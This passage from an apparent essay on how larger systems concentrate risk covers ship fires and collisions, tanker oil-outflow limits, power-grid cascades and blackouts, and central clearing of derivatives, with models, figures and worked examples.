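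The fire on the Maersk Honam, which killed five people, shows how little a crew can do even when the ship's paperwork is in order. The ship was less than a year old and could carry 15,282 TEU. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Fire on board Maersk Honam at Arabian Sea on 6 March 2018* (2020), the official Singaporean report, describes what happened after a smoke alarm sounded at about 19:45, some 900 nautical miles west of India. All 27 crew members responded. They cooled the boundaries of the burning hold and released carbon dioxide into it, but the fire kept burning. Heat and smoke made it hard to close the hold's ventilation flaps, and toxic smoke entered the living quarters just behind it. The ship was 353 metres long, and its equipment list included five sets of breathing apparatus. The crew abandoned ship at about 22:15, and another vessel reached their lifeboat more than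 three hours later.

Coast guard and company vessels then fought the fire for about five days. The likely source was a block of 54 containers of a chlorine-based disinfectant, out of 7,860 containers on board. The Maritime Executive's *Dangerous Goods May Have Caused Maersk Honam Fire* (2020) notes that investigators ruled out misdeclared goods. The shipping code had put the disinfectant in a milder hazard class than chemicals with similar properties, so even a correct label gave too little warning.

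The ship was not due to dock in Dubai until 22 May, 11 weeks after the fire. Even owners of undamaged cargo then had to post security of 54% of its value to get it back, according to gCaptain's *Maersk Honam Final Report Inconclusive on Fire’s Source*. The rule, called general average, is that the shipowner and all the cargo owners share the cost of saving a voyage. TradeWinds' *Maersk Honam* put the expected insurance bill at more than $500 million. The ship was carrying 12,416 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units) of containers, so that is about $40,000 per TEU. A South Korean yard rebuilt the ship, which went back to work in August 2019.

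Help is often far away, and few tugs, cranes and ports can handle the largest ships. Régis Broudin, who heads marine claims at Allianz, says a large ship is often a total loss by the time suitable tugs and salvage teams arrive. Even a fire in port can be hard to deal with. The ONE Henry Hudson burned for several days at Los Angeles in November 2025, and officials called the salvage the most technically demanding in the port's recent history (Schuler, *General Average Declared Following Multi-Day Fire on ONE Henry Hudson*, 2025). But extra firefighting vessels seem to have limited the fire damage to the Marie Maersk, which can carry over 19,000 TEU (The Maritime Executive, *Maersk Declares General Average After Container Fire Aboard Marie Maersk*, 2025).

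Some car carriers now carry 10,000 vehicles under safety standards largely unchanged since ships carried half that number, Anastasios Leonburg, a risk consultant at Allianz, said in the 2026 review. Their decks have few walls so that drivers can load them quickly, but this also lets a fire spread the whole length of the ship. Most have overhead sprinklers, which are poorly placed to reach the battery on the underside of an electric car. The Felicity Ace sank after a fire in 2022, and the Morning Midas sank after one in 2025 with around 3,000 vehicles aboard. Leonburg's colleague Justus Heinrich thinks nobody in the trade has the power to insist on better protection or on carrying fewer cars.

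### Blocked channels and a fallen bridge

When a large ship has an accident, most of the damage can fall on people who have nothing to do with the ship. On 23 March 2021 the Ever Given, a 20,000-TEU ship, ran aground in the Suez Canal in high winds. The ship is 400 metres long, more than the width of the canal, so it jammed against both banks. A ship half as long might have grounded in the same wind and left room for others to pass. The same mistake therefore does much more damage once a ship is longer than the channel is wide.

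Dredgers and tugs freed the ship after six days, by which time about 400 others were waiting. If they had failed, salvors would have had to unload some 18,000 containers with specialist cranes, according to Allianz's *Shipping losses remain at historic lows* (2021). Goods worth nearly $10 billion normally passed through the canal each day, but most were delayed rather than lost, so the loss was a small fraction of that. The canal authority first demanded $916 million in compensation, later reduced its claim to $550 million, and held the ship and its cargo until a confidential settlement in July.

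The Dali was less than half that size, at about 10,000 TEU. On 26 March 2024 a loose wire caused the ship to lose power as it left Baltimore, and it hit and knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six men working on the bridge. The port's main channel took 11 weeks to fully reopen. In November 2025 Maryland estimated that a new bridge would cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. A container ship had hit the same bridge in 1980 and done only minor damage, but the Dali was about ten times as large. Neither the Ever Given nor the Dali appears in the count of lost ships, because both sailed again.

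Insurers call the total value that a single event could destroy an "accumulation". (They also face accumulation when many of their customers rely on one AI model.) At $40,000 of goods per TEU, a full 24,000-TEU ship carries almost $1 billion of cargo. But the largest accumulations occur where many ships gather. During the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, Allianz Commercial counted about 1,150 cargo ships in the Persian Gulf, worth around $125 billion including their cargo. Splitting the same cargo among smaller ships would not have reduced that exposure.

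### Why ships grew

Owners built larger ships mainly to cut the cost of carrying each container. A hull of the same shape with sixteen times the capacity needs roughly 60% less plating per container, and crews hardly grow. The Maersk Honam had a crew of 27 for more than 15,000 TEU. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated in *The Impact of Mega-Ships* (2015) that doubling the size of the largest ships over a decade had cut vessel costs per container by about a third. It also found that more than half of the latest savings came from designing ships for lower speeds rather than from making them larger.

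Fortune (2015) attributes the shift to larger ships partly to rising fuel costs and the financial crisis, and the timing fits this account. Owners cancelled orders when trade collapsed in 2008 and 2009, and when they resumed ordering, they wanted almost only very large ships. Hyundai Heavy Industries had built 82 ships of more than 10,000 TEU since 2010 but had received only five orders for ships of around 5,000 TEU.

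The maximum size of container ships has barely grown since 2020 even as losses fell, which suggests that safety was not the main limit on size. The Algeciras, the Irina and the Grand Palais are all within about a metre of 400 metres long, and the largest ports can berth and turn ships of that length. Owners are now ordering many smaller ships as well. BIMCO's *Container ship order book hits new record high* (2026) counts more than 1,350 ships on order with a combined capacity of 11.8 million TEU, an average of about 8,700 each.

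Ship design is more evidence that safety did not determine how fast ships grew. The 747 had four hydraulic systems, but container ships of any size normally have only one main engine and one propeller, as the Maersk Honam did. Stronger steel, better weather forecasts and satellite navigation must have made very large ships easier to operate, and owners would hardly have risked so much cargo on one ship if ships still sank as often as they used to. But there is no sign that a regulator raised a size limit because the safety record had improved.

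Insurance did little to hold size back either. IUMI (2025), the marine insurers' international association, lists larger ships and the accumulation of risk among the market's persistent challenges, but also reports that new capital was pushing hull premiums down in 2024. The law spares shipowners much of the cost of a disaster. Under general average, cargo owners bear part of it. The Dali's owner and manager asked an American court to limit their liability to about $44 million under an 1851 law that ties liability to the ship's value after the accident. Owners who keep the savings from a larger ship but pay for only part of the damage it can do will choose larger ships than they would if they had to pay for all of it.

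### Did expected loss fall?

Expected loss per tonne carried very probably fell between the 1990s and 2015. The number of ships lost halved while seaborne trade roughly doubled, so ships lost per tonne fell by about three quarters. To offset that, the cost of the average lost ship would have had to quadruple after inflation, which is unlikely because most ships that sink are old and cheap.

The record since then is less clear. Cefor, the association of Nordic marine insurers, covers about half of the world's ships above 20,000 gross tons. Cefor's *Ocean Hull Report 2025* reports that close to 0.05% of insured ships become total losses each year. But claims above $10 million rose from 9 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and the average claim cost per ship in 2024 and 2025 was 33% higher than in 2021. *Elevated cost of hull claims* (Seltmann, 2026) reports that 2026 is the fourth year in a row with a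 claim above $50 million.

Size explains only part of that increase. Repair prices rose, the fleet got older, and seven of the 18 large claims in 2024 were for machinery damage other than fires. Claims above $10 million made up only 17% of hull costs over the past decade, so ordinary breakdowns still raise the average more.

Cargo claims, by contrast, have mostly fallen. In Europe they went from more than 65% of premiums to just under 45% in six years, according to IUMI. Since premiums have closely followed the value of world trade, insurers are probably paying out about 30% less for each dollar of goods shipped. In Asia, however, claims rose from around 45% of premiums to roughly 55%.

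None of these figures includes the Baltimore bridge. The world's ships carry more than 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year, and premiums for hull, cargo and some liability insurance come to about $3 a tonne. A $5 billion accident once a decade would add about 4 cents a tonne. So the average loss has still fallen even when the Dali accident is counted, although replacing that one bridge could cost about half of what the world's shipowners paid for hull insurance in 2024.

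### A limit on the size of an oil tank

Oil tankers are a rare case in which regulators directly limited the size of a single failure. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, which its owners had earlier enlarged to about twice its original capacity, hit a reef off Cornwall and lost its entire cargo of about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. In October 1971 the United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, adopted limits on how much oil one accident could release. Too few countries ratified the limits for them to take effect on their own, but the 1973 MARPOL convention included them and applied them to tankers ordered from 1974 onwards.

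The designer had to assume a gash of a standard size anywhere along the side or bottom of the ship, and add up the oil that would escape from every tank it opened. For a ship of D deadweight tons (the weight it can carry), the limit was:

Largest permitted outflow = 30,000 m³ or 400 × ∛D m³, whichever is greater, up to 40,000 m³

The second term exceeds 30,000 only above about 422,000 tons, so the limit was the same for almost every tanker. The rules also limited each tank at the side of the ship to normally no more than 75% of the permitted outflow, usually 22,500 m³, and each tank in the centre to 50,000 m³. Centre tanks could be larger because a collision is less likely to reach them, and because the calculation assumed that a tank holed from below would lose only a third of its oil, since the pressure of the sea holds much of it in.

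A tanker with 350,000 m³ of cargo, half of it in side tanks, would therefore need at least eight side tanks and four centre tanks. Owners paid for the extra steel walls, pipes and valves, and crews had more tanks to clean and inspect. But owners could still build a hull of any size and keep the savings on crew and fuel that came from a larger ship. The largest tanker ever built, the Seawise Giant, reached about 564,000 tons around 1980.

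The Exxon Valdez, completed in 1986, tested the idea when it struck a reef in Alaska in 1989. The rock tore open eight of its eleven cargo tanks, far more than the standard gash would have reached. About 41,000 m³ of oil escaped, more than the 30,000 m³ the rules allowed for. But four fifths of the cargo stayed on board, and salvors pumped it into other ships.

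## Interconnected power grids

A power grid is harder to divide than an oil tanker, because the wires that spread a failure also carry backup power from elsewhere. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) counts more than 3,200 separately owned grids in the United States. Those on the mainland form three large networks: the Eastern, the Western and Texas.

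### Why companies connect their grids

Power companies connect their grids partly to share spare capacity, as in the earlier example of 100 companies. (Clearing houses pool money for the same reason.)

Larger grids also have a steadier frequency. On an alternating-current (AC) grid, conventional generators turn in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Losing a 1,000-megawatt (MW) generator removes about 1.4% of the supply on a grid the size of Texas at its winter peak, but only 0.14% on a grid ten times as large, so the frequency falls much less.

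The third reason is trade, which has little to do with safety. A connected company can buy power wherever it is cheapest. Brummitt and colleagues note that the links between grids carry more and more power traded over long distances.

For grids, then, the growth itself causes the safety gain.

### How one failed line becomes a blackout

Electricity on an AC grid spreads over every available path. When a line fails, its flow immediately shifts to the remaining lines, much as users of a failed AI service may switch to its rivals. *Cascading Link Failure in the Power Grid* (2010) describes this shift of load onto neighbouring equipment as the essential process in a blackout.

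Suppose four identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, together bring 240 MW to a city.

1. With all four working, each carries 60 MW.
2. One line fails, and the other three carry 80 MW each, which is still within their limit.
3. A second line fails, and the remaining two carry 120 MW each. They heat up and sag, and automatic switches may disconnect them.
4. When one of the two disconnects, the last line would have to carry all 240 MW, so it disconnects as well and the city loses power.

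On a real grid the city would have other, longer connections. The flow would move to those next, and the overload would spread outwards.

Grid operators follow a rule called n-1, under which no single failure may cause a blackout. The four lines satisfy this rule. But after one line fails, the operators must cut the flow to 200 MW so that the grid can survive a second failure, and they can do that only if they know about the first.

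In Ohio on 14 August 2003, a power line failed and the operators did not notice. Over the next three hours, the failures spread to Michigan, then to Ontario and New York. The blackout cut power to 50 million people, some for up to two days. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) cites estimates that it contributed to 90 deaths and cost $6.4 billion. According to *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (2013), hundreds of organisations each run part of the connected American grids, and none knows the state of a whole grid.

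### A model of the best grid size

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, took up Haldane's question about the right size for animals and applied it to grids. They used a computer model called OPA, after the institutions that developed it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska). It simulates a grid day by day over many years:

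1. Demand grows by 0.005% a day, or about 1.8% a year, with random variation from day to day.
2. Each line has a small chance, p₀ = 0.00025, of failing by accident that day.
3. After a failure, the program adjusts the output of the generators to meet demand over the remaining lines, and cuts customers off only as a last resort.
4. Any line that becomes overloaded in the process fails with probability p₁. The program then repeats step 3 until no more lines fail. The demand that it has had to cut is the size of the blackout.
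5. The lines involved in the blackout get 7% more capacity, and generators grow when the spare margin falls too low.

The grid stays close to its limits because engineers strengthen whatever failed, and rising demand then uses up the extra capacity. Newman thinks real grids behave the same way, because companies "don't invest in more equipment than they need", as AIP Publishing's *Is the Power Grid too Big?* (2014) quotes him. This resembles the Peltzman effect, with customers' demand absorbing the safety margin.

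Carreras and colleagues built artificial networks of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes (points such as power stations or substations), with about three connections per node. They compared each larger network with separate 100-node networks that had the same total number of nodes, such as one network of 1,600 with sixteen of 100.

The large connected network had fewer blackouts than the separate networks, because it had more generators to draw on and more routes to its customers. The average blackout cut off nearly the same share of total demand in both cases, but the distribution of blackout sizes had a much heavier tail in the large network. The probability of a blackout fell exponentially with its size in the separate networks, but followed a power law in the connected ones. The power law began to show at 800 nodes and was clear at 1,600.

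Suppose a blackout affecting 2% of customers is ten times rarer than one affecting 1%. If probability falls exponentially with size, a blackout affecting 10% is a billion times rarer than one affecting 1%. Under a power law, it is only about 2,000 times rarer.

A grid with fewer blackouts of the same average size loses less power in an average year. So on a simple count of power lost, the large network is better, and any case for smaller ones depends on large blackouts being worse than their size suggests. Carreras and colleagues took the cost of a blackout to be the power lost multiplied by how long it lasts. They had no data on duration, so they assumed that it grows in proportion to the power lost, which makes the cost grow with the square. If L is the power lost, P is total demand and B is a constant:

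Risk(L) = B × P² × probability(L) × (L/P)²

This is the case a = 2 from the worked example at the start. Adding up the risk over blackouts of every size gives a total for the connected network and another for the separate ones. The optimal network size is the one at which the connected network's total compares most favorably with that of the separate networks.

| Chance that an overload becomes an outage (p₁) | Optimal size in nodes | p₁ × optimal size |
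|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 230 | 17 |
| 0.037 | 332 | 12 |
| 0.028 | 449 | 13 |
| 0.018 | 656 | 12 |
| 0.009 | 1,895 | 17 |

The optimal size is roughly proportional to 1/p₁. The last column would be constant if the relationship were exact, and it stays between 12 and 17 while the optimal size grows eightfold. When lines are half as likely to fail under an overload, the best grid is about twice as large, and so is the largest possible blackout.

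This is a formal version of the idea that better safety leads to larger failures, but it concerns what planners should do rather than what they do. A planner who counted large blackouts at their full squared cost would still build a larger grid as the equipment improved, so a larger worst case does not prove that anyone has been careless.

Going somewhat over the optimal size does limited harm in the model. With p₁ at 0.037, the best size is 332 nodes, but a connected network still has a lower risk than separate 100-node networks until it reaches about 1,000 nodes. With p₁ at 0.075, the limit is about 500 nodes.

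### How far to trust the model

Carreras and colleagues obtained the largest optimal size, 1,895 nodes, by extending a fitted curve past 1,600 nodes, the largest network they simulated. It applies to equipment that they considered probably more reliable than today's. The 1/p₁ relationship depends heavily on that one value. A power law fitted to all five sizes in the table has an exponent of −0.99, almost exactly the −1 that the relationship requires. Without the largest size, the exponent is −0.73, and halving p₁ would make the optimal grid about two thirds larger instead of twice as large. The optimal size clearly rises with reliability, but how fast is uncertain.

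The models' node counts don't apply directly to real grids. The western North American grid has more than 16,000 nodes, but Carreras told Fairley, in *Time to Rightsize the Grid?*, that one node in some of the team's models stands for about ten real ones. Newman added that the networks were idealised and uniform, without a real grid's variety of voltages and branching. AIP Publishing's press release gave the optimal size as 500 to 700 nodes, and Fairley gave it as 700 to 1,000, but no single figure means much without a value for p₁. NBC News took the paper as a call to break up the American grids, but Carreras said the results could not support that.

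The measure of risk also leaves out the money that customers save through trade between regions, which would favour larger grids.

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) reported that the heavy tail appears in records of North American blackouts, where it follows a power law. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) used a different model of cascades and found that under some conditions the power law covers a wider range of blackout sizes as the network grows, which supports the link between grid size and the tail.

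However, *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a different explanation. City sizes, like blackout sizes, follow a power law, and when a failure cuts off part of a grid, the number of people affected depends mostly on the largest city in that part. In American data, the exponents for city sizes and blackout sizes are very similar. If so, dividing a grid may reduce the risk of very large blackouts less than the OPA model suggests, because a failure in a smaller grid that contains New York can still black out the city. Dividing the grid could still have helped in 2003, when one cascade reached several large cities.

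### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. It was also the first in which excessive voltage caused the cascade.

The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and a surplus pushes the voltage up unless generators, or coils called shunt reactors, absorb it. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence of events that ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts found.

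Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid had two episodes of oscillation. The first came from equipment in southern Spain. In the second, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other, which can happen only on a very large grid. Operators damped both by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain.

Soon after 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut off automatically to prevent damage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW elsewhere. Each disconnection left less equipment to absorb reactive power, so the voltage climbed and more plants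 disconnected. At 12:33:21 the AC lines to France disconnected, and within seconds the whole peninsula had lost power.

The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They cut off customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But the problem was too much voltage, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which raises voltage further. Large grids also benefit from inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of Europe.

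The main weaknesses were in Spain. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's press presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Spain also let its main network run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, and some generators were allowed to disconnect at 435.

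A failure that began in Spain therefore also blacked out Portugal, but it stopped at the French border, apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of southern France. The connections to France and Morocco then helped with the restart. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions on their own failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. But ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Sun, that doubling the connection capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery. The Spanish and Portuguese governments have still asked the European Union to help build more links.

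The recovery gives a rough check on the squared cost in the OPA model. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to recover, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12. Spain lost more than four times as much power but took only a third longer to recover. If duration always grew this slowly with size, the exponent a would be about 1.2 instead of 2, and the best grid would be larger than the table shows. This is weak evidence because it compares two neighbours in a single blackout, and Portugal's recovery depended partly on Spain's.

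### Texas, February 2021

Texas runs its own grid, with only a few links to its neighbours. In February 2021 extreme cold froze power stations, wind turbines and gas wells there and in the states to the north and east. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body responsible for grid reliability (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in Texas for more than two days. That was almost half of Texas's record winter demand.

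Early on 15 February the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They did so by cutting power to customers, reducing demand by 20,000 MW at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost at between $80 billion and $130 billion.

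Texas could import no more than 1,220 MW, about 6% of the demand it was cutting off. Its neighbours MISO and SPP, which run the grids across much of the central United States, belong to the Eastern network. MISO imported nearly 13,000 MW at the peak, mostly from areas further east that the cold had not reached. MISO and SPP together never had to cut off more than about 3,400 MW of demand.

Stronger links would have helped Texas, but by less than these figures suggest, because the same cold hit its neighbours. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) points out that if Texas had imported more power, the neighbouring MISO and SPP grids would have had less. The lines from the east were also close to their limits, and MISO had to cut off more than 2,000 MW of demand to avoid overloading them. Pooling works best between regions with different weather. The inquiry still recommended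 that Texas consider more connections. S&P Global (2021) cites an estimate by a renewable-energy association that each additional 1,000 MW of links to the Tennessee Valley would have saved Texans nearly $1 billion.

The 2003 blackout cut off about 11 times as many people as the Texas outages, but fewer than half as many died, and it cost roughly a tenth as much after adjusting for inflation. Texas suffered more because people went without heating for days in freezing weather. A small grid that has to cut customers off for days can do more damage than a large one that collapses and restarts within two days. The number of people who lose power, or any formula based only on the size of a blackout, is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

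### Designs between one grid and many

Carreras and colleagues suggest a compromise: a grid of several regions, each tightly connected inside but only weakly connected to the others. The regions could still share power on ordinary days, and the weak links might stop a cascade from leaving the region where it started.

Brummitt and colleagues had studied this compromise three years earlier with a simpler model, in which load builds up on each node like grains of sand. When a node holds too much, it passes a grain to each of its neighbours, which may then overflow too. The model had two such networks with sparse links between them. Raising the share of linked nodes from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network could take some of the excess load. Beyond that point, more links made large cascades more likely again. The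 extra links let in cascades from the other network and increased the total load the system could hold, so there was more load to spread.

Two connected power networks can together suffer larger cascades even at the level of connection that best protects each one separately. Owners who add links to protect their own customers may therefore make the worst failure of the whole system larger. If one network is larger or more heavily loaded than the other, the level of connection that is best for one is not the best for the other.

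The two models give different results for small failures. Connecting networks makes blackouts rarer in the OPA model but makes small cascades more common in the sandpile model. A likely reason is that the sandpile model has no operator to adjust generation after a failure. OPA is closer to a real grid in this respect, so its result deserves more weight.

Later work with OPA has not found a single best strength for the links between regions. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2016) varied the reliability of these links in *The Impact of Local Power Balance and Link Reliability on Blackout Risk*. Both increasing and decreasing it made blackouts of some sizes more likely and others less likely. Regions whose generation didn't match their own demand made the whole system less reliable.

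Direct-current (DC) links are the main way to build weak connections between grids. A station at one end converts alternating current (AC) to DC, and one at the other end converts it back, so the two grids can exchange power without being synchronized. Frequency disturbances don't cross the link. According to *SPARC* (2026), a study of cascades in Europe, the Nordic grid and Great Britain's grid connect to the rest of the continent only through such links. DC links also protected Québec in 2003, according to *Contingency Identification of Cascading Failures in Power Transmission Networks* (2019).

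Engineers have proposed going further and dividing existing grids into smaller AC regions joined by DC links, which they call DC segmentation. *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (2025) cites a study that applied OPA to the European grid and found that segmentation could reduce the risk of large cascades at a reasonable cost. That study comes closest to testing the 2014 argument on a real grid's layout, although it examines where to divide a grid rather than the 1/p₁ relationship.

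DC links also limit how much power neighboring grids can send in an emergency. The links that shielded Québec in 2003 were the same type as those that let so little power into Texas in 2021. Texas could have had larger ones, since a DC link's capacity depends on how much its owners are willing to spend. How operators control the links also matters. During the Iberian collapse, the DC line to France kept transferring a constant amount of power until three seconds after the AC lines had disconnected. The panel concluded in its final report that the handling of the links with France may have made the collapse worse, according to The Olive Press (2026).

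Planned islanding divides the grid only in an emergency, when operators or automatic switches open chosen lines so that the healthy parts can keep running on their own. *An algorithm for DC segmentation of AC power systems* (2023) compares islanding with DC segmentation, and both methods leave several smaller grids that are no longer synchronized. Islanding needs no expensive converter stations and preserves the full benefit of shared reserves until the grid is split.

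Each island must balance its own supply and demand within seconds, which is difficult. Spain and Portugal became an island when their links to France disconnected, but they had already lost too much generation to keep running. During the restart, operators struggled to keep smaller islands stable because they could not control all the connected solar and wind power. The expert panel recommended compulsory tests every three years to check whether power stations can restart without outside help and run in an island.

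## Central clearing of financial contracts

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as the price of oil, an exchange rate or an interest rate. An airline worried about fuel costs can agree with a bank that the bank pays if oil rises above $80 a barrel and the airline pays if it falls below. If oil reaches $100 and the bank then goes bankrupt, the airline loses its protection just when it needs it. Counterparty risk is the danger that the other side of a contract won't be able to pay. A central counterparty, or clearing house, takes on this risk by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer.

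### How a ring of debts disappears

Suppose firm A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million. The debts total $300 million, although each firm is owed as much as it owes. If B goes bankrupt and its creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, C receives $40 million but still owes A $100 million. If C can't find the missing $60 million, it fails too, and A loses money.

A clearing house replaces each of these contracts with two, one with each side. Each firm now owes the clearing house $100 million and is owed $100 million by it, so the $300 million of debts cancels out. B can then fail without costing A or C anything. This is called netting. Two firms can net the contracts between them without a clearing house, but no two firms in the ring have debts that offset each other. According to the economist Pirrong, in *A Bill of Goods*, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade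 looked for such rings and cancelled them voluntarily until the exchange adopted clearing in 1925.

### Who pays when a member fails

Most firms' contracts don't cancel completely, so the clearing house needs money in case someone fails. It deals directly only with its members, mainly large banks, and other firms clear their trades through a member. Pirrong (2011), in *The Economics of Central Clearing*, describes two kinds of collateral that members must provide:

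- Variation margin settles gains and losses as they happen. At least once a day, members whose contracts have lost value pay the loss to the clearing house, which passes the money to those whose contracts have gained.
- Initial margin is a deposit that each member pays at the start of a trade. It covers the further losses that could build up while the clearing house sells or hedges a failed member's contracts, which usually takes several days.

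In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate on a face value called the notional. The notional is a poor measure of the money at risk. In *Central Clearing Mandates and Market Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, Patel (2026) used about four years of market data to estimate how much a ten-year swap with a notional of $100 million could lose in five trading days. A deposit of $3.2 million would have covered the loss 99.7% of the time, and the largest loss was $4.1 million.

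Members also pay into a shared default fund. If a failed member's contracts lose $500 million before the clearing house can get rid of them, the loss might fall as follows:

| Source of money, in order of use | Available ($ million) | Used ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed member's margin | 300 | 300 |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | 40 | 40 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 20 | 20 |
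| Other members' shares of the default fund | 600 | 140 |
| Further payments that members have promised | 600 | 0 |

The order of the last three varies between clearing houses. In this example, only the failed member pays for a loss of up to $340 million, but a loss above $360 million reaches every other member. Above $1,560 million, the clearing house cannot pay what it owes. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central clearing* (2015) calls networks like this "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that they absorb small shocks but can spread large ones.

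### How clearing became compulsory

Clearing houses had served futures exchanges for decades, but banks arranged most other derivatives privately. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, nobody could easily tell who owed what to whom in these private markets. The clearing houses handled the failure much better. Lehman's losses at CME, the Chicago exchange group, exceeded its collateral in two of the five categories it traded, but Pirrong notes that spare collateral from the other three more than covered the shortfall. LCH in London closed out Lehman's swaps without using other members' money.

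In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed at Pittsburgh that standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses. The United States wrote this requirement into law in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union followed. Patel estimates that clearing houses handled about 40% of interest rate derivatives by notional in June 2009, and 87.1% of interest rate swaps in December 2024. The earlier figure covers more kinds of contract and the later one comes from an American regulator, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large to be explained by these differences.

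A few clearing houses handle most central clearing. At the end of 2014, two of them accounted for nearly 60% of the cleared transactions in BIS statistics. By 2024, LCH had over 80% of the dollar swaps that LCH and CME cleared for members' clients, according to Patel. The law professor Felix Chang points out in *The Systemic Risk Paradox* (2014) that a single clearing house serves the entire American market in exchange-traded options.

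Among the technologies covered so far, clearing is the best example of a good safety record leading officials to make the unit of failure larger. The G20 leaders chose clearing partly because the clearing houses had come through the crisis well. The laws required firms to clear their contracts but not to use a single clearing house, and much of the concentration came from economies of scale. A clearing house with more contracts can cancel more of them against each other, so it can require less collateral, which attracts still more contracts. Patel thinks clearing may be a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

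The United States is now extending compulsory clearing to Treasuries, its government bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in December 2023, partly in response to the market turmoil of March 2020, and later postponed it by a year. The SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation* gives deadlines of 31 December 2026 for ordinary purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back. Before the rule, about 25% of purchases and sales and 45% of repos went through a clearing house. Patel cites estimates that these shares will rise to about 65% and 77%.

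On 30 October 2026 the SEC exempted some Treasury repos with foreign clients and between parts of the same company from central clearing, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026). The foreign exemption is capped at 25% from the June 2027 deadline, and the cap falls each year to 10% after June 2030, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (2026).

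Until late 2025, only one clearing house was allowed to clear Treasuries. A second began clearing them in February 2026 and CME opened a third on 7 December, while both deadlines stayed the same (EconoTimes' *CME Group Launches Treasury Clearing Agency Ahead of U.S. Mandate* (2026)). This competition may not last. Patel expects economies of scale to favour concentration here too.

### When clearing one type of contract lowers exposure

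Clearing only some contracts can make banks more exposed to each other. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) gives the example of two dealers, large banks that trade derivatives with each other. B owes A $100 million on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to repay, and A owes B $150 million on interest rate swaps. The debts net to $50 million, so B can lose at most that much if A fails. If the dealers move only the credit default swaps to a clearing house, B can lose the full $150 million.

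Whether this loss of netting outweighs the gain from clearing depends on the number of dealers, N, and the number of classes of contract, K. In Duffie and Zhu's basic model, the amount that one dealer owes another in each class follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and all these amounts are independent. A dealer is exposed only when the other side owes it money. The expected value of that exposure is the standard deviation of the netted amount divided by √(2π), so a dealer's total expected exposure, before collateral, is:

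Without clearing = (N − 1) × σ√K ÷ √(2π)

With one class cleared = (N − 1) × σ√(K − 1) ÷ √(2π) + σ√(N − 1) ÷ √(2π)

In the second formula, the first term is the exposure to other dealers on the remaining classes. The last term is the exposure to the clearing house, where a dealer's positions with all N − 1 others cancel against each other. Clearing one class lowers the total only if:

K < N² ÷ 4(N − 1)

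In whole numbers, this means that at least 4K − 1 dealers must take part, which is 7 for two classes and 15 for four. With ten dealers, five classes and a σ of $100 million, the model gives these figures:

| Arrangement | Total expected exposure of one dealer ($ million) | Largest expected exposure to one counterparty ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 803 | 89 |
| One class in one clearing house | 838 | 120 |
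| One class split evenly between two clearing houses | 887 | 85 |
| Five classes, each in its own clearing house | 598 | 120 |
| Five classes in one clearing house | 268 | 268 |

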